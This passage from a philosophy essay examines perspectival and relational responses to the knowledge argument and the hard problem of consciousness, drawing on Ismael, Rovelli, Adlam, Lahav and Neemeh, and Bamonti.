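Suppose we also let Mary detect the bulb through an internal wire, use the signal to recognise the spot when she came back, and attach a label such as "this" to the state. She could then discover that "this" is the state her memory lists as "on". She would have something like the abilities Lewis described, or one of Papineau's concepts. It would be more natural to say that she knew something, but mainly because of these additions. Ismael and Rovelli's own account also requires more than a bulb. They say that first-person knowledge, which people typically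 express with "I" or "this state", is about oneself or one's own states, and a bulb is not about anything in this sense.

The robots also lack another kind of first-person knowledge. Their memories are identical, so nothing in Mary's memory indicates that she is Mary. A program steering her to square 3 would have to treat one of the three entries as hers, perhaps by marking it with an arrow, like the dot on Ismael's map. The arrow is a better candidate for knowledge than the bulb because it helps the robot navigate. But Mary could have the arrow before she reached the red spot, just as Ben knows who he is but has never felt pain.

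Ismael and Rovelli acknowledge that their argument fails if knowing what something is like is more than being in a physical state. They reply that anyone who insists on this has assumed that physicalism is false. That is a good answer to a dualist who claims to have found a contradiction in physicalism. But physicalists also need to explain why being in some physical states amounts to knowing something, when being in others, such as being broken or lit, does not.

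### Facts relative to a physical system

So far, Ana and Ben differ only in how they relate to the same facts. Rovelli also defends a much stronger view, on which the facts themselves are relative. He proposed it in the 1990s as an interpretation of quantum mechanics, the physics of atoms and particles. In Quanta Magazine's *Carlo Rovelli's Radical Perspective on Reality*, he begins with velocity. A table has one velocity relative to a person sitting at it, another relative to a passing pigeon, and a third relative to the sun. Einstein showed that lengths and times are also relative. In Rovelli's interpretation, called relational quantum mechanics, *all* of an object's properties are relative to some other physical system.

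A thought experiment by the American physicist Eugene Wigner shows why someone might believe this. Adlam (2024) describes a version in *Moderate Physical Perspectivalism*. Wigner's friend is in a closed laboratory, where she measures a particle and sees one of two possible results. Wigner is outside and applies quantum theory to the whole laboratory, including his friend. The theory gives him a superposition, a state that combines both results. If quantum theory does apply to the whole laboratory, he could later make measurements on it whose outcomes would fit the superposition but neither definite result, so the superposition can't just mean that he doesn't know which result she saw. Rovelli answers that the result is a fact relative to the friend but not yet relative to Wigner.

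In *Tractatus Quanticus*, a set of numbered propositions modelled on Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Tractatus*, Covoni and Rovelli (2025) define a relative fact using probabilities. If *a* is a possible fact about one system and *b* is a fact about another, then *a* is a fact relative to *b* when p(*a*|*b*) = 1, meaning that *b* makes *a* certain. Suppose a detector flashes green if a particle's spin is up and red if it is down, and that someone outside the room thinks the two outcomes are equally likely. For her:

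- p(up and green) = ½ and p(down and red) = ½
- p(up) = ½, so it is not a fact relative to her that the spin is up
- p(up|green) = ½ ÷ ½ = 1, so it is a fact relative to a green flash that the spin is up

The detector and the particle share one bit of information, the most that two equally likely alternatives allow. The person outside can know that the detector has registered the spin without knowing the result, just as she can know that a coin is under a cup without knowing which side is up. But Covoni and Rovelli think that, relative to the person outside, there may be no fact about the spin for her to be ignorant of.

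They conclude that the world is everything that is the case from some perspective. A perspective in this sense need not involve a mind, any more than a frame of reference does. In *Against Totalitarianism*, their introduction to the work, Ismael and Price (2026) contrast this view with classical physics, where we can explain why observers see things differently by describing how each is related to the same objects. On the relational view, it is "perspectives all the way down", with no such objects behind them.

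Covoni and Rovelli say that the riddle of consciousness comes from thinking that one system's perspective cannot be a physical fact for another. In their view, a person's knowledge consists of facts about their brain and correlations between it and other things, and someone else can learn about both by interacting with that person.

Very little of this bears on why Ana knows her pain in a different way than Ben does. Her neurons are in the same place relative to both of them, and Ismael and Rovelli do not mention quantum mechanics in their reply to Jackson. DeBrota and List point out that physicists are far from agreeing on how to interpret the theory. A physicalist can accept the reply to Jackson without taking a position on that dispute.

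### Rovelli on zombies

In May 2026, Rovelli applied his view to consciousness in *There Is No 'Hard Problem Of Consciousness'*, an essay for the magazine Noema. He says that first-person and third-person accounts are two perspectives on the same events, and that neither is primary. Ana experiences a process in her own brain, while Ben experiences the same process through his instruments. Rovelli thinks it would be strange if the process appeared the same to both of them.

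He also says that we don't need to explain why red looks red, any more than we need to explain why a cat looks like a cat. This is true if the question is why red looks the way it does rather than some other way. But Nagel had asked why there is anything it is like to be in a certain brain state, and the comparison with cats does not answer that.

Rovelli objects to Chalmers's zombie argument on the ground that his own zombie twin would be as sure of being conscious as he is. Physical processes in his brain convince him that he has experiences, and the same processes would convince the twin. If he takes his conviction as evidence of something non-physical, he is relying on a process that would have produced the same conviction without it. He calls the zombie argument self-defeating for this reason.

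This is a serious problem for dualists who think, as Jackson once did, that experiences have no physical effects. But a dualist can answer that her evidence is the experience itself, which a zombie lacks, and not just her conviction that she has it. Rovelli also says that a physical duplicate of him would have the same experiences. A physicalist should agree, but this claim follows from physicalism and so can't be used to support it.

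### Is consciousness relative, like velocity?

Rovelli uses velocity only as an analogy, but Lahav and Neemeh (2022) build a theory on it in *A Relativistic Theory of Consciousness*. If Bob is on a moving train and Alice is on the platform, Bob is at rest relative to himself and moving relative to Alice, and both descriptions are correct. Lahav and Neemeh think that a system likewise has or lacks consciousness only relative to an observer. Ana's experience is observable from the "cognitive frame of reference" of her own brain, but only her neural activity is observable from Ben's.

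They defend this with an argument about Alice and an artificial system called ALICE. ALICE has the same memories and cognitive organisation as Alice and makes the same judgements about its own experience. They begin by supposing that it is not conscious:

1. Consciousness is physical, in a sense broad enough to allow for things that physicists have not yet discovered.
2. Alice and ALICE get the same results from every measurement that they make of their own reports and judgements.
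3. Einstein argued that if two observers get the same results from all their local experiments, the same physical laws apply to both.
4. The laws that make Alice conscious therefore apply to ALICE as well, so ALICE is conscious after all.

The third step doesn't support the fourth. Einstein meant *every* local experiment, but Lahav and Neemeh count only what the two systems can find out about their own reports and judgements. Anyone who looked inside their heads could tell them apart. ALICE shares Alice's organisation but is not a physical duplicate of her, so a type identity theorist could deny that ALICE is conscious without giving up physicalism. Kromer (2026), in *Evaluating the biological relevance of the relativistic theory of consciousness*, also doubts that the theory applies to the real world, and thinks its mathematics does not help settle the question.

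It is also odd to say that Ana is not conscious relative to Ben. He can't feel her pain, but he knows that she is in pain. It is true for everyone that she feels it and he doesn't, so we can describe the difference between them without making consciousness relative.

Lahav and Neemeh argue that experience is not private because an observer can in principle change frames. But Ben could take up Ana's cognitive frame only if his brain worked as hers does and had the same representations. Bob, by contrast, can work out what Alice will measure without getting off the train, using only the train's speed and an equation.

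### Moderate and strong perspectivalism

Adlam distinguishes two views that people often confuse. Strong physical perspectivalism is the view that every fact about physical reality is relative to a perspective. Moderate physical perspectivalism limits this claim to facts about the sorts of things an observer could directly experience, so there may also be more abstract facts that are the same from every perspective.

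Special relativity is a good example of the moderate view. Two observers in relative motion may disagree about how far apart two events are in space and in time. But one combination of these two quantities is the same for both observers, and physicists use it to describe a single spacetime that contains both frames of reference. They need the separate frames to predict what each observer will measure, and the shared spacetime to show how the frames are related.

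Adlam argues that the strong view undermines the reasons people give for it. Wigner's thought experiment is a puzzle only if quantum theory correctly predicts what both he and his friend will observe. But that claim is about both perspectives, so to state it we have to compare them from outside. People also support the strong view by saying that every observer's knowledge is limited. Consider the claim "There are features of reality that my perspective fails to grasp". It can't be a fact relative to my perspective, since it concerns what my perspective leaves out. It could be a fact relative to someone else's perspective only if that person had access to mine, and the connection between the two perspectives would then need to be a fact as well. Covoni and Rovelli nevertheless say we know with confidence that reality is wider than our information about it.

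Love (2026) makes a related objection in *Consciousness, AI, and the Limits of Scientific Explanation*. He points out that the laws of relational quantum mechanics, which describe how perspectives are related, are not stated from any perspective. Covoni and Rovelli anticipate this and answer that the laws are part of our knowledge and so belong to a perspective too. They accept that their account is circular in explaining perspectives from other perspectives, but see nothing wrong with that.

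A circle of this kind may be harmless if it only describes how people come to know the laws. The coastlines in an atlas, for example, don't depend on where its author lives. To defend the strong view, Covoni and Rovelli would have to show that the laws themselves hold only relative to a perspective, not just that people always state them from one.

Bamonti's *Relational Observables and Physical Perspectivalism in General Relativity* gives a more exact reply to Adlam. Something is frame-independent if it has the same value in every frame, and frame-free if we can construct it without using a frame. Suppose one clock in an expanding universe shows the time *t* and another shows *t*³. At a certain event, the first reads 2 and the second reads 8. The curvature of spacetime there is ⅓ in suitable units, whichever clock we use to calculate it. We can cube the first clock's reading to get the second's,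 without using a clockless description of the universe. Bamonti uses a more realistic example, with two sets of GPS satellites, to argue that physical laws can connect two perspectives even if there is no frame-free reality behind them.

This is a good answer to the claim that connected perspectives must be perspectives on some further thing. But the rule for converting one reading into the other still has to be correct, and it is not obvious which clock the rule could be correct relative to. Bamonti leaves open which view of reality we should accept.

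Physicalism does not need the strong view, and would be harder to state if that view were true. The most natural reading of Rovelli's claim that Ana and Ben have two perspectives on the same events is that it holds for both of them. The supervenience definition also compares whole worlds in every physical respect. If all facts are relative and no perspective includes them all, there is no complete set of physical facts to compare. A strong perspectivalist could instead say that every fact relative to a system is either physical or necessitated by physical facts relative to that system, but physicalists usually defend a different thesis. They can accept the moderate view without changing their definition, and can explain first-person knowledge without either view.

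### Which of them am I?

If physical facts are relative, a physicalist might hope to reject List's premise that physical facts are third-personal. Perhaps "it hurts" states a fact relative to Ana's brain but not relative to Cleo's. These two claims are consistent and concern the same world, so this would also be a way out of List's quadrilemma. DeBrota and List call this option in some respects the least radical departure from the ordinary scientific picture.

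But they complain that a list of relative facts leaves open which person on it I am, and that complaint applies here too. Ana, Ben and Cleo could all accept the same list of what hurts relative to whose brain. The longer the list, the more it would resemble an outside observer's inventory of everyone.

Fine had also asked what first-personal facts are relative to. If the answer is a subject that exists outside the world it experiences, he thought the view was barely intelligible. In relational quantum mechanics, facts are relative to ordinary physical systems, which is a much better answer. DeBrota and List therefore think that relative facts work better in physics than in a theory of consciousness. But this answer also strengthens their own objection, because anyone can know that it hurts relative to a certain brain, which makes this a third-personal fact.

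Covoni and Rovelli would deny that anybody could have the complete list, because they think no perspective contains all the others. They also think the circle of perspectives ends, for each person, with the perspective she actually has. If Ana reads a list with her name on it, she doesn't need an entry marked "me", because she is the one reading. Ismael's red dot works this way, which explains how Ana can use the list to find herself.

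Covoni and Rovelli's account won't satisfy a first-person realist, who thinks there is a *fact* about which person I am, not just a way of finding out. They might reply that, from Ana's perspective, it simply hurts, and that there is no outside view from which this is merely relative to her. But they also hold that no perspective is privileged, and Adlam points out that someone who treats other perspectives as equally real is already making a claim that goes beyond her own. If Covoni and Rovelli keep this claim, Ana's pain is again one relative fact among many, but without it they have no good answer to solipsism.

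Physicalists can respond by denying that there is a further fact about which person I am. If they do, relative facts help them reject first-person realism, but do not show that first-personal facts, in List's sense, are physical.

### Why some perspectives hurt

Ismael and Price list a thermometer, a detector, a brain and a particle as examples of things that can have a perspective. Presumably a thermometer feels no pain, so if every physical system has a perspective, having one cannot be enough to explain why Ana's brain state feels like anything.

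Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *The New Tractatus Program*, accept this. They hold that all conscious perspectives are physical but most physical perspectives are not conscious. A conscious one must also integrate information over time and use it for memory, control and possibly report. Ismael's suggestion about self-modelling is similar but more detailed. These requirements exclude thermometers, but Ana's zombie twin would meet all of them. The requirements may well identify which physical systems are conscious without explaining why they are.

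Rovelli does not think there is a separate question here. He says consciousness is hard to understand for the same reason thunderstorms are, because it is very complicated, and asks how anyone can know now what a finished science of the brain will leave unexplained. This is a reasonable warning against treating present ignorance as proof of dualism. But we have some idea of how a complete account of air, water and electric charge would explain a thunderstorm, and nobody yet has a comparable idea of how an account of neurons would explain why a burn hurts.

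Love argues that science can't explain what experience is like. Physicists have rules for converting measurements made from one perspective into measurements made from another, but he argues that no such rule leads from a description of neurons to an experience. Ismael and Rovelli can answer that knowing about a state is different from being in it, so we should not expect such a rule to turn a description into an experience, just as we don't expect a calculation to put Bob on the platform with Alice.

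But Bob can calculate what Alice will measure, whereas Ben can't calculate what Ana's pain is like. The difference between knowing about pain and being in pain explains why reading about pain doesn't hurt, but it doesn't explain why someone who has read everything about pain would still not know how it feels. To explain that, a perspectival physicalist has to appeal to how people think about experience, as Papineau and Balog do, or accept, with Howell, that some physical facts are epistemically subjective.
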